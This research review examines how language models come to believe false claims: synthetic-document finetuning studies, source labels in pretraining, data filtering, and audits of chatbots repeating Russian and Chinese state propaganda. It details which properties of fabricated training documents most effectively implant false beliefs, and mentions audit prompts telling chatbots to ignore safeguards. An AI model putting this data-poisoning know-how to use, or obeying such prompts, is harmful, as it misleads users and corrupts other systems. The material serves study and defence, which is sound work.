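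Authority had a much clearer effect when the evidence was in a prompt. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues gave their finetuned models a full account of the truth. This account changed the models' answers least when it appeared in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), more when a user presented it with confidence and authority, and most when it seemed to come from a web search. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also found that credible sources had more influence, even when the model had already committed to an answer. But sensitivity to the source can also lead a model to a wrong answer. The original Llama had learned the truth, yet it often agreed with the false account when a web search appeared to return it.

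### What did change belief

In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted the false account in places, supported it only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with the account strengthened belief in it substantially, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic strengthened belief much less.

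Krestnikov's work with maths problems also suggests that consistency matters. In one experiment, he kept the set of possible wrong answers the same and varied the method of choosing among them for the training data. The network gave the right answer about 5 percentage points more probability than its frequency in the data when it couldn't learn the pattern behind the choice, and about 7 points less when it could. A network is more likely to learn errors that follow a pattern because learning them helps it predict the text.

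The variety of the training documents affected how deeply models believed a claim more than whether they believed it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At the least varied extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim about as well as the other models, but were much worse at using it in estimates and related reasoning.

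Belief also depended on the number of documents, usually appearing between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000 it was high for the more plausible claims, while for the egregious ones it kept rising up to 40,000. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked about as well as always using new documents. For an egregious claim about a programming convention, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50% with the same total amount of training.

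Finally, belief after training depended on how plausible the model had found the claim beforehand. Before training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the probability it gave to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in belief after training on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well. Some of the relationship can be explained without learning, because even before this training the model often preferred the false version of events from after its knowledge cutoff.

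The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to these results, which is the kind of curve Bayes' rule predicts. If the documents together have a likelihood ratio of 100, a claim given a 20% probability before training rises to 96%, while one that began at 0.1% rises only to 9%. Equally strong evidence can therefore persuade a reader of a claim about how Kansas voted but not of a claim about cake. The match with Bayes' rule is only approximate, because the share of a model's answers that favour a claim isn't the same as the claim's probability.

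This is a form of cross-referencing, since the model's existing knowledge affects what it takes from a new text. But that knowledge is about the subjects of the claims, such as ovens and elections, not the people making them. In Bayes' rule, it enters through P, whereas knowledge of the source would enter through R. A model that relies on P alone has some protection against absurd claims but almost none against plausible lies about subjects it knows little about, where knowing the source would help most.

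### Would a careful reader have believed it too?

A person who found thousands of textbooks, articles and manuals that all gave 450°F, and none that disagreed, might well change their mind without checking who wrote them. Agreement on that scale can outweigh almost any difference between sources.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has one chance in a million of being true, and treats each document as separate evidence. If each document comes from a source with a likelihood ratio of 4, 10 documents bring the claim to even odds. If the ratio is only 1.1, about the same as for the drug company's spokesperson, the reader needs 145. After 40,000 documents, the reader is certain in both cases, and anyone who measured belief only at that point would conclude that the source made no difference.

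Real models needed far more documents than this reader, but the same problem could arise with them. Any effect of the source should be easiest to see while belief is still rising, and by 40,000 documents belief in many of the claims had levelled off. But this levelling off can't be the whole explanation. On the test that compared full accounts, lay language lowered belief, so a drop could still show up, yet changing the names made no clear difference there either.

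A more careful reader would ask whether the documents were independent. If there is a 1% chance that someone would have produced the whole collection even if the claim were false, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, however large the collection grows. R is 100 in the example above, so the careful reader would accept the Kansas result and reject the cake temperature. Llama behaved roughly the same way, except that it often accepted the cake temperature too, even though the recipes it had seen in pretraining contradicted it.

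So the credibility test alone doesn't show that models are more gullible than a sensible person. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to showing this.

### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues added a warning to the top of every document that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. In a second version, they also specified in the warning which parts were false. In a third, they introduced each document as "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

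These warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The models understood the warnings. When the researchers showed a model one of the documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that the document was false.

No careful reader would react like this. A document gives no support to its claim if its own author admits that it is a fabrication, and neither do 40,000 such documents, so the size of the collection doesn't justify the models' reaction. The size may still have hidden part of the warnings' effect, since Slocum and colleagues don't report how well the warnings worked with only a few thousand documents.

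The researchers also tested whether knowing about synthetic document finetuning makes a model less likely to believe the false claims. Before training a model on the false documents, they trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique, with references to the test claims removed. This didn't reduce belief, and neither did putting the post in a finetuned model's system prompt. Yet when the researchers asked the original Llama how machine-generated the training documents looked, it rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic. A reader who knew about the technique and could tell that the documents were synthetic would have had reason to doubt them, though not to reject them outright, since machine-written text can be true. The training results show no sign of such doubt.

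One intervention did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the false account, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer favoured the false claims. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document than in a conversation.

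In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that the strength of training also affects whether a claim stays tied to the context in which the model learned it. They put a statement of the false claim in front of each document and trained a model to predict only the document. At the lowest of three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, the model acted on the claim only when the statement was in its prompt. At the two higher rates, it came to believe the claim even when the statement was absent. Heavy training might likewise cause a model to lose a link it had first learned between a claim and its source.

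### Why a claim in the prompt is easier to drop

Slocum and colleagues compared their finetuned models with a Llama model given the claims only in its prompt. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. The prompted model applied most claims in practical tasks and estimates about as readily as the finetuned models did, but it responded differently when someone challenged it.

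For example, the prompted model answered that Kansas had approved the abortion amendment. When told that it had been finetuned on something false, it correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The finetuned model, given the same instruction, still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

A claim in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still produce its old answer, and it can identify where the new claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger placed false claims in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and found that when it followed a claim, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it followed the claim without naming the prompt only 9% of the time.

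They also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared much more often when the original model processed a false claim from its prompt than when the prompt was empty. Models finetuned on a claim showed no such increase for that claim, but they still showed one for false claims they hadn't been trained on. Slocum and colleagues' simpler classifier, however, mostly classed prompted claims as true. Their study used a larger model and much more persuasive prompts, so both results may be right, but it remains unclear how firmly a prompted model rejects a claim it is repeating.

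### A fairer test

A better test of whether sources matter in training would use claims that the model does not already rate as clearly true or false, such as whether an invented oven coating shortens baking times. It would also use two real sources that differ in reliability, for example a consumer-testing magazine and a retailer with a record of false advertising. Before training, the experimenter would check by prompting that the model rates the magazine as more reliable and agrees with it when the two sources conflict.

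In the training documents, the magazine would report that the coating works and the retailer would report that it doesn't. A second copy of the model would train on the same documents with only the names swapped. Both copies would then answer questions that mention neither source. The difference between their answers would be the effect of the source and not of style, since the rest of the wording would be identical. Each document should name the source before the claim, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had less effect when they came at the end.

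The experimenter should also vary how many documents each source contributes. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes training a model on true and false versions of the same statements, with the false share set at levels such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and tracking which version the model prefers as training proceeds. Varying the retailer's share of the documents in the same way would show how many of its documents it takes to cancel one of the magazine's. A Bayesian who treated the documents as independent evidence, with likelihood ratios of 4 for the magazine and 1.5 for the retailer, would need about 3.4, while a model that ignored the names would need one. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn models' preferences between sources in a prompt, so the number might be close to one in training too.

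An effect could disappear with 40,000 documents because the model is already convinced, or with ten because it has learned nothing. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest measuring belief repeatedly from a few hundred documents up to about 10,000, the range in which models usually came to believe a claim.

A third copy of the model could be trained on documents that carry random tags with a track record instead of real names. If those tags made no difference either, the experiment would be too insensitive for its other results to mean much. If the tags made a difference and the names did not, pretraining probably taught the model what people think of the magazine and the retailer, but not to learn more from one than from the other.

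## Labelling training documents with their source

The false documents about cake named their sources only in the text itself, but developers usually have a better record of where a text came from. The program that downloads a web page also stores its address. Most developers discard it before training, but they could put it at the top of the document as a source label. Researchers have tried this and several other kinds of label, mostly to test whether they help models learn faster.

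### How junk crowds out facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented millions of people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. They used how accurately a model reproduced these facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, and one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

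Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other invented people. Few of these people appeared more than once, and the models learned almost nothing about them. But the junk made the models learn useful facts much more slowly. In some runs, the researchers marked each useful biography with a single special token at the start.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful facts stored, compared with the first row |
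|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Junk | 100 | as little as 5% |
| Junk | 300 | 33% |
| Junk | 600 | 67% |
| Junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Junk, with useful biographies marked | 100 | 50% |
| Junk, with useful biographies marked | 300 | 100% |

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with Wikipedia's domain name. When each fact appeared 100 times, the marker raised the amount the model stored about tenfold.

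Nothing in the training data explained the marker. Junk and useful biographies used the same kinds of sentence, so without markers the wording didn't show whether a birthday was worth storing. Each junk biography pushed the weights towards a date that would probably never appear again. Facts that follow a marker do recur, so storing them keeps reducing the loss. This is probably why ordinary training strengthened learning after the marker, much as it did for Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliable tag. Marking the junk instead also worked, which suggests that the model only needed a way to distinguish the two kinds of text.

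This method of finding good sources depends on repetition. None of the junk was false, and the useful facts counted as useful only because they recurred. By this standard, a site that published the same false claims in hundreds of articles would rank above a local newspaper that reported each true fact once.

### Web addresses on real pages

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of real web pages, starting each page with a label giving its domain name, such as wikipedia.org. They left the labels out for the last tenth of training, because a model trained only on labelled pages did badly when prompts had no label. The model averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7 after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion tokens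 to reach 56.7.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain the gain. Suppose all text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit. A model that doesn't know which site it is reading has to average over both:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, site) × p(site | text so far)

With a source label, the model doesn't have to guess which site a document came from. In Gao and colleagues' example, a page about Apple's Tim Cook might be a biography or a joke about his surname, and the web address helps the model predict which.

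Gao and colleagues suggest that their model may have learned to favour pages from useful sites, or may only have organised its knowledge better, without learning which sites were good. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, but the model could still have learned which strings marked reliable pages. However, labels giving a page's topic, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well (56.6), and a topic reveals little about whether the author is reliable.

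Later results are mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, followed the same recipe with different data and tests and got no improvement. They did better by mixing in a few unlabelled pages throughout training, which raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when prompts included five solved examples, but by only 0.2 points without them. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared more kinds of label.

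| Label at the start of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, whole numbers | 46.6 |
| Quality score, ten times finer | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 |

"Quality" here means how educational a page is, as scored by a program that imitated a language model's ratings. The collection included only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5, so the whole-number scores gave just three labels, which may be why they didn't help. Full addresses also have an advantage unrelated to reliability, because they often end in a short summary of the page, which reveals some of the words to come.

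Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, suggest why labels help more with long prompts. They trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars, and in some runs half of the strings carried labels identifying the rules behind them. Given the first five symbols of a new string, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the rates were 82% and 83%. The model trained with labels was worse at inferring the rules from a short string, perhaps because it had less practice. This could matter for chatbots, because users' questions are often short and unlabelled.

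Labelling training documents with their source is practical at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large released model whose developers labelled each training text with its type, language, subject and source.

### Better scores and better judgement

None of these gains shows that a labelled model discounts false claims. Most of the tests cover subjects such as school science and common sense. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, comes closest to testing for discounting. Gao and colleagues' labels raised the score on it from 35.2 to 38.5, but two models without labels, one trained on more text and one on more carefully selected text, both scored 37.8. The gain of 3.3 points could also be due to chance, since each model was trained only once and tested on no more than 1,000 questions.

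A model could make full use of labels and still repeat a bad source's claims. Suppose the seller of a supplement wrote 90% of the text about whether it cures migraine, and 98% of the seller's answers are yes. A medical journal published the rest, and 5% of its answers are yes. If the question carries no source label, a model that has learned both sources perfectly will answer yes with a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 89%. This calculation weights each source by its share of the text on the subject, whereas discounting would require weighting it by how often it is right.

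If the user puts the journal's label before the question, the probability falls to 5%. Labels therefore let users choose whose answer they get. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests of common sense, the model trained with labels scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% when the prompt started with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it started with that of 4chan. But the addresses of invented quiz sites also raised scores, so the model may have been responding to a hint about the format of the questions.

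Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether source labels help a model choose between conflicting answers. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model may have learned both facts without learning which country each applies to. The researchers trained models on news articles with and without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time. When trained with labels, the larger model shifted its preference towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases, compared with 21.4% when trained without them. Both answers are true somewhere, so the test measured whether the model knew where a claim applied, not whether it knew which claims to believe.

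The random-tag experiments measured trust, but only in finetuning. Researchers could repeat them in pretraining by adding pages from two invented sites to the real pages, one site that the other pages usually confirm and one that they usually contradict. They could train models with and without the pages' web addresses, then ask about claims that only one of the two sites had made, without naming the site.

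### Teaching a model to name its sources

If a model could identify the source of something it had learned, users could judge that source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the surnames of the people in it. Using half of the documents, they then trained the model to answer questions and give the identifier of the document that contained the answer. They tested it on the other half.

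The model did poorly when the identifier appeared only once in each document, whether at the start or the end. Khalifa and colleagues think it connected the identifier with the whole document rather than with each fact in it. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, but the training text became about 80% longer. Putting the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which made answers longer.

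Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags worked best before the claim, while these identifiers worked best after each fact. A developer who wants a model to learn less from a bad source and to name that source later may therefore need labels in both places.

Wineburg's historian traced a detail to a novelist and then told himself to forget it. Khalifa and colleagues' model learned to name its sources, but their experiment couldn't show whether it would also discount an unreliable one, because all its documents were equally reliable. Each fact also came from a single document, whereas a real claim may come from thousands. To save money, the researchers suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, but the model then couldn't identify what it had learned from doubtful ones.

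### Removing, weighting or labelling

Developers who don't want to treat all sources alike have other options. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes several ways to use a score for each text, in that case a score for how well the text fits human preferences. They work equally well as ways to use a reliability score. If each document d has an importance w(d), the loss becomes

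L = −Σ w(d) log p(d)

Removing poor documents sets w to 0 for any that score below a threshold. Weighting makes w rise with the score. Labelling leaves w at 1 for every document and adds the label to the text.

| Choice | Who judges the sources | Main cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove poor sources | The developer | Loses their true claims | Keeps every error in approved sources |
| Give them less weight | The developer | Needs a score for every source | Enough repetition outweighs a low score |
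| Add a neutral origin label | The model, by comparing texts | A few extra tokens per document | Consistent falsehoods can earn trust |
| Add a human reliability rating | Expert or volunteer raters | Research on every source, with regular updates | Spreads the raters' mistakes to every document |

Removing documents wastes more than developers may expect. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with some of the filters. But models with at least 330 million weights, after enough passes through the data, predicted three collections of cleaner text best when nothing had been filtered out. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped. This conflicts less with Allen-Zhu and Li's results than it seems to, because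 the harm from the junk data in their experiments also shrank as training went on. However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, the advantage of not filtering might appear only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 100,000 times what a model with 7 billion weights would need for one pass through that archive.

The filters selected text by features such as language, repetition and resemblance to good writing, and none of them checked facts. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm if it looks just like high-quality text. They say they didn't find much of it in Common Crawl, but it would be hard to find because of that resemblance.

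Removal also depends heavily on accurate judgements about what to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became substantially worse when errors were deliberately added to the labels used to make those judgements, but it also describes ways to build good filters from poor classifiers.

Giving a source less weight is gentler, but it offers little protection when the source has many false documents. If a site has 40,000 of them and each counts for a tenth as much, together they have roughly the influence of 4,000, which is within the range where Slocum and colleagues' models usually came to believe a claim.

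Labelling keeps the text that filtering would remove, and the two can be used together. Gao and colleagues' pages had already passed a quality filter. Applying that filter again raised the average score by 0.3 points, while adding the pages' web addresses raised it by 1.0.

A language model can also write the labels. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model rate documents on five qualities, including factual density and accuracy, and combined the ratings into an overall label from "low" to "high". In one experiment, they labelled only the mathematics and code in the training data of a model with 7.5 billion weights, and its average score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. A model can check a proof or a program from the text alone, but not the budget of an obscure agency, so it would probably give a well-written lie a good label.

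It is also unclear whether a model that understands a reliability rating would use it during training. Slocum and colleagues' warnings had little effect on whether models learned plausible claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' meaningless tags did affect learning, once other training texts had shown which tags were reliable. A reliability rating may need similar support from the rest of the training data.

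### What a rating leaves out

In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), Schlichtkrull reports that a popular chatbot denied war crimes after its web search returned Syrian state news. A journalist or historian would first have asked who ran the outlet. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 reports from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website. Each report describes an outlet's owners, funding, political leanings and failed fact-checks. He removed the site's ratings and calls the remaining descriptions media background checks.

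GPT-3.5 recalled only 22.7% of the facts in these checks from memory and 26.1% with web search. The scoring method was imperfect, giving the original reports only 84.1% when compared with themselves, but the model clearly lacked much of what the volunteers knew. Its reports were still useful. Eleven researchers compared GPT-4's answers to questions on disputed subjects, written with and without a background check on the source. In 220 comparisons, they preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the one without it 26 times. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.58 for those without. They were almost evenly split on which answer gave a better understanding of the subject, with 69 votes for the answer with the check, 56 for the one without and 95 ties. The researchers judged the quality of the answers but did not count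 false claims.

A description of a source lets a reader distrust it on only some subjects. Someone who knows that the Syrian government ran an outlet can reject its account of a chemical attack and still believe its football results. A reader given only a single score can't make that distinction. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a central weakness of rating whole sources, and Guan designed the village experiment to isolate that weakness. Schlichtkrull's examples include outlets that are unreliable only on healthcare or on a particular advertiser.

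Human raters also miss many sources. Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments, and nine of those reports were incomplete. Developers who removed every unrated source would lose much of the web, particularly in languages that the raters don't read.

Ratings can be politically biased too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, calls Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Schlichtkrull warns that the reports may also be biased. Agreement between rating organisations doesn't rule out bias, because they may share a political outlook.

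Suppose raters give the same low rating to many sites that are right half the time and to a few political sites they dislike that are right 95% of the time. If the disliked sites supply a fifth of the low-rated documents, those documents will be right 59% of the time. A model that learned how far to trust the rating would trust the accurate sites far too little and the others slightly too much. Labelling documents with their web addresses would let the model tell the two groups apart. Adding quality scores to the addresses lowered test scores in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, and finer quality scores added no lasting benefit in *Beyond URLs*.

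Asking a second organisation to check the raters doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to vouch for that organisation. Schlichtkrull accepts that background checks can help only readers who already trust some sources.

Even a perfect rating of sources would not remove the false claims that good sources make. Suppose a reliable newspaper publishes 100,000 claims, of which 98% are true, and a poor site publishes 1,000, of which 70% are true. The newspaper contributes 2,000 false claims and the site contributes 300. Removing the site would eliminate 13% of the false claims but also lose 700 true ones. Labelling the newspaper could make its errors harder to correct, as happened with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' mostly reliable tag.

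*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for models that check claims against documents in a prompt. The content of the evidence should decide the verdict, and reliability labels should affect only how confident the model is and whether it looks for more evidence. The researchers swapped "high" and "low" labels while leaving the documents unchanged, and the models' confidence and searching changed as the rule requires in 49 of 50 comparisons. A model in training can't look for another document when a label lowers its confidence, so it depends on the developer to have included one.

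## Propaganda sites written for models to read

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that publish unreliable text. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, Nelly P. (2026), writing for CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network, counts 15,046,455 articles between June 2023 and late October 2026, on 88 sites in 47 languages. The network adds about 18,000 more each day. The sites copy all their articles from Russian state media (such as the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti), official websites, and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram.

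Viginum, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

### Who the sites are for

The idea that the network writes for language models comes from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) concludes that the network "appears to be set up" to flood models with pro-Kremlin content. The evidence is indirect, and much of it is the sites' low readership. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT.

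A propaganda site that wanted human readers but failed to find them would look much the same. Some people do come across the articles, since CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language versions of Wikipedia. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's stories, but that doesn't show that its operators share his aim.

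The evidence is better for a different Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The documents describe plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks, with the stated aim of influencing search engines and chatbots. The plans for Germany alone involved about 200,000 web pages.

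### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and tested ten chatbots on each claim with three kinds of prompt. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim. The "leading" prompt was worded as if the claim were true, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available there. The "malign" prompt was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes by instructing it to ignore its safeguards.

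Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Answers that repeated the claim but urged caution still counted as repeating it.

NewsGuard's audit found 56 answers that linked to the network's false stories, citing 92 articles in total. This is far less than NewsGuard suggested when it wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The audit's percentages imply that 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those did not link to the network's false stories. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, and others may have found the claims on the Russian sites that the network copies.

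### A much lower count

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025 for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited the Pravda network, and only four of those used it to support a false claim.

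Five of the questions came from NewsGuard. Another three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and another five concerned details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots cited the network 14 times in response to NewsGuard's questions, 20 times in response to the detailed ones, and never in response to those about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, and not because Russia has manipulated the models.

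The evidence for this is weaker than you might expect from 416 answers. All 34 citations, 28 of them from Copilot, came in response to five questions. Five questions picked at random from the 13 would include none of the three well-known claims about 20% of the time.

### How 5% and 34% can both be right

Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes-or-no questions, while two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim ("leading" prompts) or tried to elicit it ("malign" prompts). In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that repeats false claims in 5% of answers to innocent prompts, 30% to leading ones and 65% to malign ones would score 33% on NewsGuard's mix. NewsGuard published only the combined figure, so nobody outside the company can check how much the wording mattered.

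It can't have been the only cause. NewsGuard also asked, in neutral wording, whether members of Ukraine's Azov battalion had set fire to an effigy of Trump, and four of its ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

The two studies also scored answers differently. Ten of the answers that cited the network without supporting its claim described "conflicting reports", and ten more called the claim unverified. NewsGuard might have counted some of these as repetitions with a caveat, but counting all 20 would raise the rate in the second study only from 5% to 10%.

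NewsGuard also tested more chatbots than the four in the reply, including Inflection's and Perplexity's. In its later audit of false claims in the news, these two repeated the claims 57% and 47% of the time, against an average of 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). And by late April, the chatbots' web searches could have found NewsGuard's report, published in early March. That report refuted the claims in the five borrowed questions, so the first audit may have partly filled the gap it was measuring.

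Neither figure shows how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because both teams started from known false claims. Most people ask chatbots about other things.

### Audits from 2026

Three audits from 2026 also got very different rates. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked neutral and leading questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, but used no malign prompts. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes an audit by Demos, a British think tank, which used stories from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects that pro-Kremlin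 sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover.

| Audit | Claims tested | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, July | 15 state-backed falsehoods | 6 chatbots | About three-quarters of answers refuted the claim |
| Demos, July | 50 narratives from one sanctioned organisation | 5 models | 17% served the propaganda, 31% omitted the source's status, 52% rejected the claim |
| GDI, October | Contested or false claims in data voids | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

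GDI's high rate supports the view that gaps in coverage matter, although GDI didn't test well-covered claims for comparison. The rate also depends on what counts as repeating a claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). In the other answers that repeated it, the models attributed the claim to someone, questioned it or contradicted it.

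One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Auditors who ask each question only once could therefore record either result.

NPR also compared chatbots with web search. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results left them unchallenged most often.

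### Training or search

The network's text can end up in a chatbot's answer in two ways. The chatbot can find an article through a live web search and read it in context, or a developer can include the article in training data, so that the model later repeats its claims without looking anything up. Blocking a site immediately stops the chatbot from reading it through search, but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

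Most of the audits can identify how a chatbot picked up a claim only when it did so by searching. A link to an article is good evidence of a search, and so is knowledge of a very recent event. The article about the effigy of Trump dates from February 2025, weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, so the chatbots had almost certainly not learned the story in training. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of answers to typical users' questions and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time, which also suggests that it found them by searching.

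In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, but it never cited the Pravda network. Those answers may reflect training, other web pages or guesswork. The researchers define "grooming" as getting disinformation into training data, but their main test of it was which questions produced citations. That test provides little evidence about whether training on the network's articles has changed any model.

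For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these had been in a single monthly release, they would have made up only about one page in 50,000. Slocum and colleagues used as many documents for one false claim, whereas the network's articles cover many subjects.

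A page's presence in the archive also doesn't mean that a model trained on it, because developers filter what they take. DFRLab gave a large Llama model the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it produced the rest almost word for word. The model could not do this for another Russian operation's website, though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda network's articles existed, so the test could not include them. Reproducing an RT article doesn't show that the model treats the article's claims as true.

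The best evidence that state media can influence models through training comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely available training collection shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or curated. The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B further pretraining on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. The original model agreed that China is an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news denied it. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

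This experiment isolates the training route, but it tested only one small model and measured favourable opinions rather than belief in particular falsehoods. The evidence for commercial models is less direct. They could complete between 3% and nearly 10% of distinctive state-media phrases, so they had probably trained on such text. Waight and colleagues also report that, in a blinded comparison, human judges found the models' answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of cases. The state wrote most of its media text for Chinese readers, so text can influence a model even if nobody intended it to.

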